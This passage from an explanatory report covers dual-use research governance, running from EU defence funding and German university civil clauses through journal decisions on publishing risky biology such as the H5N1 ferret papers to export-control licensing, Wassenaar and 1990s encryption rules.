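| EIC Accelerator, for start-ups and small companies | Allowed if they also advance civilian use | Not allowed |
| EIC scale-up scheme, which invests in growing companies | Allowed | Allowed for critical defence technologies |
| Everything else | Only if the project itself aims solely at civil uses | Not allowed |

The European Innovation Council (EIC) began using its powers to support dual-use and defence companies in June 2026, a first for any Horizon Europe scheme, according to Science|Business' *Starting this month, the EU innovation agency can support dual-use and defence*. Dual-use companies can apply for grants of up to €2.5 million and investments of up to €30 million, and there is a separate €100 million call for defence companies that want to grow (UkraiNet, *The European Innovation Council (EIC) is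 to also fund defence*).

The exceptions make the programme less open. Defence support is limited to companies in the EU, Ukraine and associated members of the European Economic Area, and companies controlled by other countries generally need security guarantees. The EIC can also restrict dual-use calls to EU members or selected partner countries. If dual-use funding spreads to ordinary university projects, similar restrictions could exclude foreign collaborators who are welcome today.

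The larger decision is whether the next programme, which will run from 2028 to 2034, can support dual-use work. The Commission proposed allowing this in July 2025. In September 2025 research ministers accepted dual-use projects in principle, but only with safeguards, according to Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme*. The university association CESAER (2026) suggested amendments to the proposal in March 2026, and Parliament and governments do not appear to have adopted it by 5 December 2026. The 2025 regulation expressly leaves their decision open.

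### German civil clauses

A civil clause (*Zivilklausel*) is a university's commitment to research only for peaceful or civilian purposes. The University of Bremen was the first to adopt one voluntarily, in 1986. By early 2014, 14 universities had done so, according to the Humanistische Union's *Kriegsrelevante Forschung an deutschen Universitäten* (2014). The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the conservative CDU party, later counted about 60 universities and colleges with civil clauses, and five states whose higher education laws included, or had once included, one.

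Many civil clauses only state a principle, but the Technical University of Berlin has procedures. Under its 1991 rules, listed in *Bestehende Zivilklauseln* by Hochschulen für den Frieden, which campaigns for civil clauses, applicants should declare that their project does not serve military purposes. If doubts remain, the university will not manage the money or employ staff paid from it. It also gives none of its own research funds to arms-related work. A professor remains legally free to choose a topic but would struggle to run a large project without the university's administrative support.

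These rules rely on applicants to describe their own purposes honestly, and outsiders can check little. According to Berlin's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus, the state government said it had no information when members asked about research projects at the city's universities, including how many were confidential.

In November 2013 it emerged that the Pentagon had funded research at several German universities, including some with civil clauses. Those with clauses may have ignored them, or they may have decided that the research was civilian even though the Pentagon was paying for it. A clause that restricts only the purpose of research, not who funds it, allows the second interpretation, which many supporters of civil clauses would see as a loophole.

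Universities have recently started to weaken their civil clauses. Paderborn's senate did so in July 2026, and its student parliament called the change a de facto abolition (Studierendenparlament der Universität Paderborn, *Stellungnahme Zivilklausel*). The University of Kassel's senate voted to change its clause on 4 November, although 82% of the students who took part in a ballot wanted to keep it (dpa-AFX, *Uni Kassel ändert Zivilklausel*, 2026). The old clause committed research and teaching to exclusively peaceful goals and said that they should serve civil purposes. Hog (2026) reported before the vote in *Zivilklauseln unter Druck* that the new draft instead encouraged researchers to contribute to peaceful coexistence and to be aware of how hard it is to separate civil from potentially military uses.

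Bremen's clause has been in state law since 2015, so the university cannot drop it on its own. Böhm (2026) reported in *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen* that the CDU and the liberal FDP announced on 3 December 2026 that they would challenge it in court. Henrike Müller, the Green politician who had proposed putting it into law and is now the state's science minister, also wants to abolish the clause.

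### Bavaria's ban on civil clauses

Bavaria went furthest in rejecting this separation. Its 2024 law on supporting the armed forces forbids universities to restrict research to civilian uses and allows Germany and its NATO allies to use research results for military purposes. It also said that universities should cooperate with the armed forces, and required them to do so if the state's science ministry found this necessary for national security.

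A teachers' union and about 200 people challenged the law through a procedure that lets any citizen ask Bavaria's constitutional court to review a state law. The court's *Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026) struck down the duty to cooperate, because only the federal parliament can make laws on defence, but left the general recommendation to cooperate in place.

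The ban on civil clauses also remains in force, but the court did not fully rule on it. The plaintiffs argued that a university's freedom includes the right to refuse military partners. The state government replied that the law was a "ban on a ban" protecting researchers who wanted to do military work, and that universities could still make non-military research their main focus. According to the Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof's *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026), the judges agreed that the ban favours individual scientists' freedom, but said that only a university or similar body could complain about lost self-government, and none had joined the case. A Bavarian university could therefore still bring a challenge, though it would have to sue the state that funds it.

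### Japan's science council

The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, declared in 1950 that it would never take part in research for war. It repeated the pledge in 1967, after news that the US Army had helped fund a physics conference in Japan.

The issue returned in 2015, when the defence ministry's procurement agency began offering research grants to universities and companies. The programme's budget grew from 300 million yen that year to 11 billion in 2017. In March 2017 the council issued a statement that reaffirmed both earlier pledges. It objected that ministry officials would supervise the projects and that the government would intervene too much in research. Because others can put results to military use against a scientist's wishes, the council wanted careful judgement before research begins, starting with the source of the money. It had no power to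 forbid such projects, but it asked universities to set up ethical and technical reviews of them.

University applications to the programme fell from 58 in 2015 to 23 in 2016 and 12 in 2018. The statement probably discouraged some, but the steepest fall came before it. By 2025 there were more applications than in the first year.

In July 2022 the council's president, the Nobel laureate Takaaki Kajita, wrote to the government that it was no longer realistic to divide advanced research into dual-use and other work and judge it on that basis alone. Newspapers reported this as acceptance of dual-use research, while the council insisted that its 2017 statement still stood. The two positions are compatible because the statement was about the source of funding and the letter was about the subject of the research. But the letter made it harder for a university to cite the council to justify avoiding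 a field just because it might have military uses.

### Judging the purpose or the funder

The Human Brain Project, an EU programme that ran from 2013 to 2023 and used computing to study the brain, had to focus on civil applications. Its ethics researchers thought that the division between civil and military missed much of what could go wrong. In a 2018 opinion on "responsible dual use", they proposed looking for four kinds of worrying use. The examples here are illustrations:

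- political: a government uses brain research to influence or manage its citizens;
- security: police use brain scans to pick out suspects;
- intelligence: a spy agency uses them in interrogations;
- military: an army connects soldiers' brains to weapons.

The EU rule classes a police scanner as a civil application, but not a defence application for treating soldiers' head injuries. Many scientists would find the scanner more troubling than the treatment. The four categories help identify such cases, although they overlap, since an army, a police force and a spy agency could all buy the same scanner.

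The project also proposed judging research by its purpose instead of its funder. On this view, a Pentagon grant for treating head injuries could be acceptable, and a civil grant for a tool to monitor protesters might not be. This is fairer to individual projects, but purpose is harder to check, because the contract names the funder while applicants describe the purpose themselves. Funders also influence the purpose of research by choosing topics and sometimes by controlling publication. A university could sensibly treat military funding as a reason for closer review, but not as proof of a military aim.

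### Conscience and defence

Supporters of separation want scientists to be able to work without contributing to war, and they think the public will have more trust in universities that stay out of it. *Zivilklausel Uni Kassel* (2026), by the staff campaign Zivile Uni Kassel, adds that the clause attracts students and employees, and that concentrating on the military narrows people's idea of security. The clause was popular with students who voted in the ballot, but there seems to be little evidence on whether such clauses affect trust outside universities.

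Opponents of the separation point to Europe's need to defend itself. Riho Terras, vice-chair of the European Parliament's defence committee, wanted the EU's research programme to fund openly military work, and said that the term dual-use "was invented because nobody wanted to invest in defence", according to Science|Business' *Plans foresee the European Innovation Council abandoning its exclusive focus on technology*. New military technology also increasingly comes from civilian companies, which invest more and work faster. Under a strict separation, European armies could end up buying from abroad technology that European scientists had helped to invent. But the European Defence Fund already pays for military research, so this argument supports better links between the programmes at least as much as merging them.

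Opponents also argue that civilian and military research can no longer be separated. Stefan Stache, a union representative in Kassel's senate, replied that civil goods have always had military uses, and that research should be judged by its purpose. That test works for a project to improve a missile or a hospital scanner, but less well for basic research on new materials, which may have no particular intended application.

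Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, a paper on military uses of AI, that institutions refusing military money lose resources to competitors that accept it. In their simple model, an institution gains more from accepting the money when its rivals refuse it. With the values they chose, every institution settles at a restraint of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. These values are illustrative, so the result is not a prediction about real universities, but the incentive to accept may make a voluntary clause hard to keep. The paper calls for institutions to have a binding right to veto transfers and uses of research, with protection for people who refuse.

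In *Für eine starke Zivilklausel an der Uni Kassel*, the Zivile Uni Kassel campaign proposed an elected ethics commission whose decisions would bind the university. The draft that went to the senate left the judgement to individual researchers instead. A professor can usually turn down a military project, but a doctoral student whose salary depends on the professor's grant may find that much harder.

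## Limiting what scientists publish

Funding rules and project reviews act before an experiment. Once a laboratory has a dangerous result, scientists, journal editors and officials have to decide who may read it. They have five main options:

- publish the work in full, sometimes with an editorial on its benefits and the precautions the team took;
- redact it, which means publishing the finding without the details that somebody would need to repeat it;
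- restrict access, by giving the missing details only to approved people;
- delay publication, for example until a treatment exists;
- classify the work as a government secret.

Journals have almost always published in full.

### The 1985 directive

US policy mostly either classifies research or lets scientists publish it. In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet bloc was using university research to improve its weapons. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. It concluded that a lot of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come through universities and open scientific communication.

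President Reagan responded with the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), often called NSDD-189. Under this policy, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It excludes industrial design, industrial production and research that a company keeps to itself. If national security requires control over federally funded work at universities and laboratories, the government has to classify it. Before awarding a grant, agencies are supposed to decide whether to classify the work, and they are supposed to review their grants periodically.

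Classification works best at the start of a project, when scientists can still turn down secret work or move it to a secure building. It is much harder after a surprising discovery in an ordinary university laboratory, where students, visitors and collaborators may already know the result.

The directive forbids other restrictions "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which can include export control laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* warned at the time that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole. The Defense Department later reaffirmed the policy to its own agencies, according to AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. The directive limits only the government, so an editor can still refuse a paper for any reason.

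### The polio paper and the editors' statement

In 2002 Eckard Wimmer and colleagues at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported in *Science* that they had made infectious polio virus without starting from the natural virus. Several members of Congress criticised the editors for publishing the paper. Critics feared that it would serve as instructions, and that similar work might one day produce smallpox, which would make guarding the last two official stocks of that virus less effective.

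Defenders of the polio paper argued that scientists needed to know about the danger to prepare for it, and that nobody could check the result without the methods. Only the second argument supports printing the methods, because a redacted paper could have given the same warning.

The American Society for Microbiology urged the National Academy of Sciences to bring publishers, scientists and security experts together. They met on 9 January 2003, and the next day a smaller group discussed what journals should do. These discussions led to the Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). Its 32 signatories included the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, several government officials, and Wimmer. Hagmann reported in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research* that some people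 saw the statement as an attempt to pre-empt heavy-handed regulation.

Nearly everyone at the meeting agreed that some information is too dangerous to publish, although they could not define it with a list. If an editor concludes that a paper's potential harm outweighs its potential benefits, it "should be modified, or not be published". But the signatories also promised to print enough detail for other scientists to reproduce the work. These commitments conflict when readers need the dangerous detail to repeat the experiment. The group offered no rule for that case, so each editor has to decide.

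### The 1918 influenza virus

In 2005, *Science* published a study in which researchers reconstructed the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. The bioethicist David Resnik writes in Rappert and Selgelid's book that the Department of Homeland Security asked the NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisory board, to review the paper first. The board voted unanimously for publication. The journal's editor, Donald Kennedy, said publicly that he would have ignored the board if it had voted against it. Kennedy had signed the 2003 statement, which left the decision with editors.

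Supporters expected the study to help doctors understand deadly influenza at a time when bird flu was causing alarm. Opponents objected that it gave terrorists a guide to recreating one of the worst viruses in history. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, points out that the paper came at the end of a long series of funded and published studies. Officials could have asked years earlier whether they wanted the series to continue. By 2005, blocking publication would have withheld only the last part of the work.

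In another paper that year, two researchers analysed how an attacker might poison the US milk supply with botulinum toxin. The study involved no dangerous organisms, laboratory animals or human subjects, so no university safety or ethics committee would have reviewed it, and the journal was the only checkpoint. The health department asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish it. The editors met officials to discuss the risks and benefits, and then published it.

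### How often journals have intervened

Editors have rarely used the power they claimed in 2003. Rappert reports that, in a sample of 16,000 manuscripts sent to the American Society for Microbiology's journals after they adopted the statement, three received an extra biosecurity review. Between 2005 and 2008 the Nature Publishing Group identified dual-use potential in 28 of 74,000 biology submissions and rejected none of them for that reason.

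These figures may mean that dangerous papers are rare, or that reviewers do not recognise them. Rappert suspects that the way people frame the question also matters. Editors tend to assume that research is beneficial and ask for evidence that it is dangerous. Such evidence is hard to find, because a virologist usually knows little about what terrorists want or can do. Each paper also adds only a little to what is already in print, so somebody can nearly always argue that earlier papers had already done the damage.

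Some scientists restrict their own work before submitting it to a journal. In a 2007 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, nearly one in six said that worries about bioterrorism had led them to change their research, such as what they studied or how they communicated it. Only 16% of those invited completed the survey, and people who worry about misuse were probably more likely to reply.

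Most journals had no procedure for such papers. Resnik and colleagues contacted a random sample of 400 biomedical journals. Of the 155 that replied, only 7.7% had a written dual-use policy, and 5.8% had reviewed a dual-use paper in the previous five years. One editor apparently thought that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review, according to *One Study, Two Paths*. In an earlier survey of 28 leading journals that regularly published research with biosecurity implications, a quarter had a policy. The journals most likely to receive a dangerous paper were therefore better prepared than average, but most still had no policy.

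### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams submitted papers on altering H5N1 bird flu to spread between ferrets. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison to *Nature*. The US government asked the NSABB whether the journals should publish them. Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), who both served on the board, recall in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* that it had probably not foreseen what a problematic paper would look like until it received these two.

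In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the findings in redacted form and that only people with a proven need receive the full details. It feared that anyone with basic laboratory skills could otherwise make a virus capable of causing a deadly pandemic. Supporters of the research replied that the details would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses.

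About 40 influenza researchers then agreed to a moratorium on this kind of experiment, which lasted a year. The moratorium did not settle what should happen to the two papers. In February 2012 the World Health Organization convened a meeting where participants heard unpublished information about the experiments. They concluded that the journals should publish the papers in full once somebody had worked out how to explain them to the public.

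The board met again in late March and reversed its decision, voting unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish a revised version of Fouchier's. The majority cited new information that made immediate misuse look less likely and the public health benefits look larger. In a letter that reached the press, one dissenter complained of a bias towards finding a way "to get us out of this difficult situation" at the expense of rigorous analysis.

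The new information may well have been persuasive, but the dissenter had a point about the method. The board said it had relied on its 2007 framework. Rappert notes that the framework set out who should review risky research and in what order, but not how to weigh future harms against future benefits. The 12 members on one side and the 6 on the other had no common measure that could have settled their disagreement.

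### A licence to publish

Fouchier also needed his own government's permission. The American debate took Dutch officials by surprise, and they saw an export licence as the only tool available, according to slides from UNODA (2021). They treated sending the manuscript to *Science*, an American journal, as an export under a 2009 EU regulation meant to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

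Fouchier at first planned to submit the revised paper without a licence, CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012) reported on 17 April. Doing so could have led to up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He soon applied under protest, and the government granted the licence at the end of the month.

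*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June. The European Society for Virology's *ESV letter on Gain of function GOF research in Virology* (2015) attributes the seven-week gap to the licence. CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* reported that Fouchier's revised manuscript still had to go through peer review at *Science* when the licence was granted, so the licence probably explains only part of the gap.

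Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that scientists do not need export licences to publish. On 20 September 2013 the District Court of North Holland ruled for the government. The judgment meant that similar H5N1 studies in the Netherlands would also need a licence, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*.

The appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015, on 15 July according to Arms Control Law or 22 June according to UNODA's slides. The judges held that the lower court should not have taken the case, because Fouchier had applied for and received a licence. They did not decide whether publishing a paper is an export.

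Erasmus had removed the precedent against it, but because Fouchier had obeyed the government, the courts could not rule on whether the government was right. The next scientist in this position could get a ruling by refusing to apply for a licence, but would risk prosecution. The European Society for Virology added that nobody knew whether the government would have let Fouchier publish in a European journal. Subscribers everywhere can read a European journal, so a rule based on the publisher's location would not have protected anyone.

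### Why redaction failed

Removing details from the bird flu papers would have been easy, but nobody had a way to share those details with the people who needed them. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* explains that one of the laboratories was Dutch and one of the journals was international, so no authority was able and willing to decide who should receive the full information. An American agency could perhaps have vetted American virologists. But health officials in Asian and African countries where H5N1 was infecting poultry and people had at least as strong a claim to the information. Somebody would have had to vet them too, and then keep them from passing it on.

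US policy was another obstacle. Imperiale and Casadevall explain that the 1985 directive required the papers to be either published in full or classified, unless officials invoked export controls. They considered classification unworkable because the teams had done the research openly. It would have made even less sense for the United States to classify results that a Dutch laboratory already had.

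Some of the information had also circulated already. Fouchier had announced the results at a meeting in Malta before the board saw the paper, and editors, reviewers and board members had read the manuscripts. Even a carefully redacted paper would have shown other laboratories that the experiment could succeed, which is useful to anyone deciding whether to try it.

Redaction did happen in 2013, when researchers found what seemed to be a new botulinum toxin that available treatments could not neutralise. They consulted several US agencies and decided to withhold its genetic sequence until an antidote existed, and *The Journal of Infectious Diseases* agreed to publish without it. This was much simpler than the bird flu case because the researchers wanted the restriction and had not yet released the sequence.

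However, withholding the sequence prevented other laboratories from checking the finding or starting work on a treatment. Later tests showed that existing treatments neutralised the toxin. The precaution was reasonable given what the authors knew, but it delayed the work that showed the danger was smaller than they had thought.

### Journals and preprint servers today

Journals still normally publish papers in full. According to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, only a minority of life-science journals have written policies on dual-use risks. Reviewers eventually favoured publishing even the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* finds that journals hardly ever reject papers on biosafety or biosecurity grounds. It recommends that more journals consult experts from several fields and publish the reviewers' comments,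 so that readers can see how an editor weighed the risk.

Journals with dual-use policies generally rely on outside advice. In 2010, editors at Nature's journals could consult a network of biosecurity advisers, and a group of senior editors shared any concerns. The journals expected the risks of publishing to outweigh the benefits "only very rarely (if at all)". The American Society for Microbiology's journals can call on many experts in microbiology and safety when they receive a worrying manuscript. Editors who go ahead with a manuscript usually ask the authors for more information about safety and security measures.

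Imperiale and Casadevall want a national board to help journals with these decisions, since editors often have to make them alone. No such board existed when they wrote in 2018, and the NSABB's opinions on papers were only advisory. The National Academies' *Policies Governing Dual-Use Research in the Life Sciences Are Fragmented* (2017) had already criticised the patchwork of US rules on spreading sensitive biological information.

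Scientists can also bypass a strict journal by posting a manuscript on a preprint server, a website that publishes papers before peer review, or by paying one of the journals that accept almost anything. In 2017 *Preprinting Microbiology* called on preprint servers to adopt screening like that of traditional microbiology journals. bioRxiv, the main server for biology, now screens submissions for material that might pose a health or biosecurity risk. But the check is quick, and authors whom bioRxiv turns away can post their manuscripts elsewhere. Withdrawing a preprint does little good once people have downloaded it.

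### What the 2026 policy asks of editors

The U.S. government's July 2026 policy on high-risk research asks journals to consider setting up review procedures for potential dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. Editors who receive such a manuscript "could consider" a review stricter than ordinary peer review. Journals face no penalty for ignoring the request, and many are based outside the United States.

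Federally funded authors have firmer duties, including the early notice to journals in their risk mitigation plans. They must also describe their precautions and any limits on information that their funder required, and say whether their university's committee has reviewed the work, but only if the journal advises authors to identify such research in their cover letters. The policy does not define "publication outlet", so it is unclear whether preprint servers should set up reviews.

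Funding conditions that limit the release of information are hard to reconcile with the 1985 directive, which allows no restrictions on reporting unclassified fundamental research unless a statute provides for them. The new policy does not repeal the directive, so a university could argue that an agency may ask it to withhold a result but may not require it to. The agencies' guidance will have to address that argument.

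The funding ban may affect journal submissions more than the request to editors does. Scientists who proposed the 1918 reconstruction or the ferret experiments today would probably not get federal money, so journals would receive no manuscript unless a private funder or a laboratory abroad took on the work.

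## How export licensing works and where it has failed

Export controls require a licence to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They rarely affect publishing, although the Dutch government demanded that Ron Fouchier get a licence for his bird flu manuscript. Most licences cover things that a company or laboratory provides to a particular recipient, such as a machine, an unpublished design or a day of technical advice.

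American export rules reach furthest because they still apply to American goods after those goods leave the country, and they can cover foreign products made with American technology. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use items, while the State Department licenses weapons and other items on the US Munitions List.

### A licensing decision in order

BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, a guide to the Export Administration Regulations, has exporters start by checking whether the regulations apply to them at all. They then work through five questions:

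1. What is the item? The Commerce Control List gives each entry a code and one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. Anything that the regulations cover but the list does not mention gets the code EAR99.
2. Where is it going? A chart sets countries against reasons for control. An "X" where the two meet means that the exporter needs a licence.
3. Who will receive it? The government publishes lists of people and organisations that exporters may not supply, or may supply only with a licence.
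4. What will the recipient do with it? Some uses, above all in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, require permission whatever the item is.
5. Does an exception apply? Exceptions can remove a requirement that comes from the list and the chart, but they generally do not help when the problem is the recipient or the use.

Exporters classify their own goods and are responsible for mistakes, though they can ask the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a ruling. An exporter who needs a licence applies to BIS, which can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.

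The best-known list of recipients is the Entity List. A committee of officials from several departments can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. This rule suits a government worried about missing a threat, but it also means a mistaken listing can last a long time.

### Catch-all controls

A list cannot include every pump, valve and computer that might help a weapons programme. A catch-all control therefore requires a licence for unlisted items when the exporter knows, or officials say, that the buyer intends a weapons-related use. BIS also calls its end-use rules "catch-all" controls.

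The UK inherited its rule on unlisted items from the EU. Under *Scope*, a chapter of the assimilated dual-use regulation, an exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted item if the government has told them the item may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for missiles that can deliver them. A second rule covers exports to countries under an arms embargo.

Catch-all controls depend on what the exporter knows, and EU law lets each member state decide whether an exporter who only suspects a weapons use must also apply for a licence. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2022), seven of the 27 members had adopted such a rule and Belgium had adopted it in part. A Dutch company that suspected a weapons use therefore needed a licence, while a German company with the same suspicion did not. The stricter rule catches more sales for weapons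 use, but it also gives companies a reason to ask their customers fewer questions.

### Sending an instrument, then an email

Suppose an American university wants to send a flow cytometer to a partner laboratory abroad. The instrument passes cells through a laser beam one at a time and measures several properties of each. Immunologists and cancer researchers use flow cytometers every day.

In January 2025 the United States added the most capable cytometers to its control list. BIS's *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025) covers cytometers with at least 26 detectors or channels, those specially designed for spectral analysis, and certain instruments that analyse whole proteins. The university's cytometer has 30 detectors, so the rule applies. The rule would have excluded it if US regulators had authorised that model as a medical device and included it on their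 published list.

The answer then depends on the destination.

| Partner's country | The instrument | Confidential design data for it |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | No licence | No licence |
| Brazil | An exception replaces the licence | An exception, if the partner promises in writing not to pass the data to certain countries or their nationals |
| Pakistan | Licence; officials judge each case | Licence; officials judge each case |
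| China | Licence; officials normally refuse | Licence; officials normally refuse |

The university must still check the recipient and the use. If it knew the German laboratory was helping a biological weapons programme, it would need a licence for Germany too and could not rely on an exception.

A month later, a scientist at the university wants to email unpublished data to the partner. If the data are measurements of immune cells from a basic research project, and the team intends to publish them, the regulations do not apply, even if the partner is in China. Emailing the manufacturer's confidential drawings of the detector would be an export of controlled technology. The 2025 entry covers only technology for developing or producing the instrument, so it does not cover ordinary operating instructions, but the rules on recipients and uses still apply to them.

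A university can be free to share everything it discovers using a machine and still need a licence to export the machine. BIS similarly advises that fundamental research with partners on the Entity List needs no licence, but sending them an item may require one.

### Foreign colleagues at home

American law also treats showing or explaining controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". In 2001, the ways of releasing technology included conversation and letting a foreign national inspect American equipment, according to *Overview of ITAR Regulations*, a handout from COGR, an association of research universities. BIS later revised the definitions in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, and an inspection now counts only if it reveals controlled technology.

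The rule does not apply to permanent US residents. For everybody else, BIS looks at the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. A Chinese doctoral student could therefore need a licence to study confidential drawings that a German student could read without one. Both students could run experiments on the cytometer, because using it would not normally reveal how to build one.

The EU has no equally broad rule. Its controls on technical assistance can cover help given to a foreign resident visiting Europe, but they concern weapons-related uses, not every item on the list.

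The exemption for fundamental research keeps most university work outside these rules. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts technology or software from such research if the researchers intend to publish it, following the approach of President Reagan's 1985 directive. The exemption does not extend to technology or software brought into the research, so a company's secret design does not become exempt because a professor needs it for a publishable study.

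According to LBNL, a US government laboratory in Berkeley, researchers also lose the exemption if they agree to let a sponsor or the government approve publication, or to limit which nationalities can join the team. Florida International University's guidance, *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research*, tells scientists to contact its export control office as soon as they learn of such limits.

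These conditions could cause trouble for biologists under the July 2026 policy on high-risk research. If a funding agency required a team to withhold some results as a safety precaution, those results might lose their exemption. Discussing them with a foreign student could then require a licence if the results concerned a controlled item.

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

An American licence requirement achieves little if the buyer can get the same machine from Japan, so governments agree on common control lists. From 1949 the United States and its allies did this through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. Members needed the committee's consent to sell the most sensitive items, so one government could block another's sale.

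Export controls did not stop the Japanese company Toshiba Machine from selling the Soviet Union advanced milling machines in the early 1980s, with controllers from the Norwegian arms company Kongsberg. American officials said the machines helped the Soviets make quieter submarine propellers. Others pointed out that Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, so it is unclear how much harm the sale did.

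CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, began in 1996. It has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Members share lists and information, but each decides whether to approve its own sales, and none can veto another's. The Australia Group covers chemical and biological goods in a similar way, and two other groups cover missiles and nuclear supplies. None of the four arrangements is a binding treaty, so their lists take effect only when governments write them into law.

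In the EU this happens through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021). Its annex combines the lists of all four groups, and every member state must require a licence to export anything on it. The regulation also introduced controls on exports of cyber-surveillance tools that could be used to violate human rights. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the exporters covered by the regulation include researchers.

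### Russia's veto

Wassenaar changes its lists only by consensus. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, Russia has used this rule to block updates since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Finland and Sweden responded with national controls on some emerging technologies, and these controls can differ in wording and coverage. A company selling the same machine from two EU countries might therefore face different rules in each, despite the EU's single market.

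*Dual-use and arms trade controls*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's review of 2025, found that the groups could still make small updates despite the veto. It also found that governments were increasingly acting alone or through other arrangements, but that nobody was making a serious effort to dismantle the groups.

To get around the veto, EU members promised one another, as members of Wassenaar, to control additional items uniformly, and the European Commission then added those items to the EU list. The *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (European Commission, 2026) counts seven uses of the Commission's power to amend the regulation's annexes between September 2021 and December 2025. Six updated the list, and the other removed Russia from the destinations eligible for simplified licensing. *The European Union Updates Its Control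 List of Dual-Use Items* (Pitet, 2025) describes the 2025 update, whose additions include machines for making peptides (short chains of amino acids).

The latest EU list came into force on 20 November 2026, according to *Check your material master*, a guide from the customs software company AEB. Its additions include chipmaking equipment, some advanced computing chips and equipment for making silicon carbide fibres. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the list puts into effect decisions made in 2025 by the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, along with additional commitments by EU members. Even undisputed changes can therefore take most of a year to become law.

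Britain now has its own version of the old EU regulation. *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), a government notice republished by Mr. Sanctions, announced new British lists due to take effect on 1 December 2026.

### Chemical and biological goods

The Australia Group began in 1985, after UN investigators confirmed that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients from Western companies, often legally. The group now consists of 42 countries and the EU. Its lists cover ingredients for chemical weapons, dangerous microbes and toxins, and equipment such as fermenters with a capacity of 20 litres or more. If one member refuses a sale, the others are supposed to consult it before approving a similar one, so that the buyer cannot simply try another country.

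In 2014 the British government said that British companies had sold Syria several hundred tonnes of chemicals in the 1980s, and that these had probably been used to make nerve agents. The sales were legal at the time but would need licences today. Syria still built up a large arsenal, so export controls came too late or left it other ways to get the chemicals.

Exporters do not always follow licensing rules. Between 2014 and 2016, three Belgian companies sent Syria 168 tonnes of a common industrial alcohol, which is also an ingredient of the nerve agent sarin, without the licences that EU rules required. A Belgian court convicted them in 2019. There is no public proof that the alcohol went into weapons. Export controls also do not stop people from buying materials within their own country. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, got much of what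 it needed through its own front companies in Japan.

The controls probably work best by making a programme slower, more expensive and easier to notice. A buyer who has to use false names and several middlemen leaves more traces for intelligence services to find. But some developing countries see the group as a club of rich exporters and argue that its controls conflict with the biological weapons treaty's duty to share technology for peaceful purposes.

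### Encryption in the 1990s

Until the end of 1996, the United States classified strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could easily export products only if their keys, the secret numbers that unlock a message, were short. The usual limit was 40 bits, which gives 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible keys. Each extra bit doubles that number, so the 128-bit keys available to American customers had about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities.

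In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations and two larger machines to break a message that the Netscape web browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key. It took him eight days, and any government could have done it much faster. Foreign customers and competitors noticed. In 1999 a team at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption.

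The rules also produced inconsistent results. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a textbook containing printed encryption code but refused a licence for a floppy disk with the same code. Prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann for almost three years after his encryption program PGP spread abroad. His supporters published PGP's source code as a book so that people overseas could scan it in.

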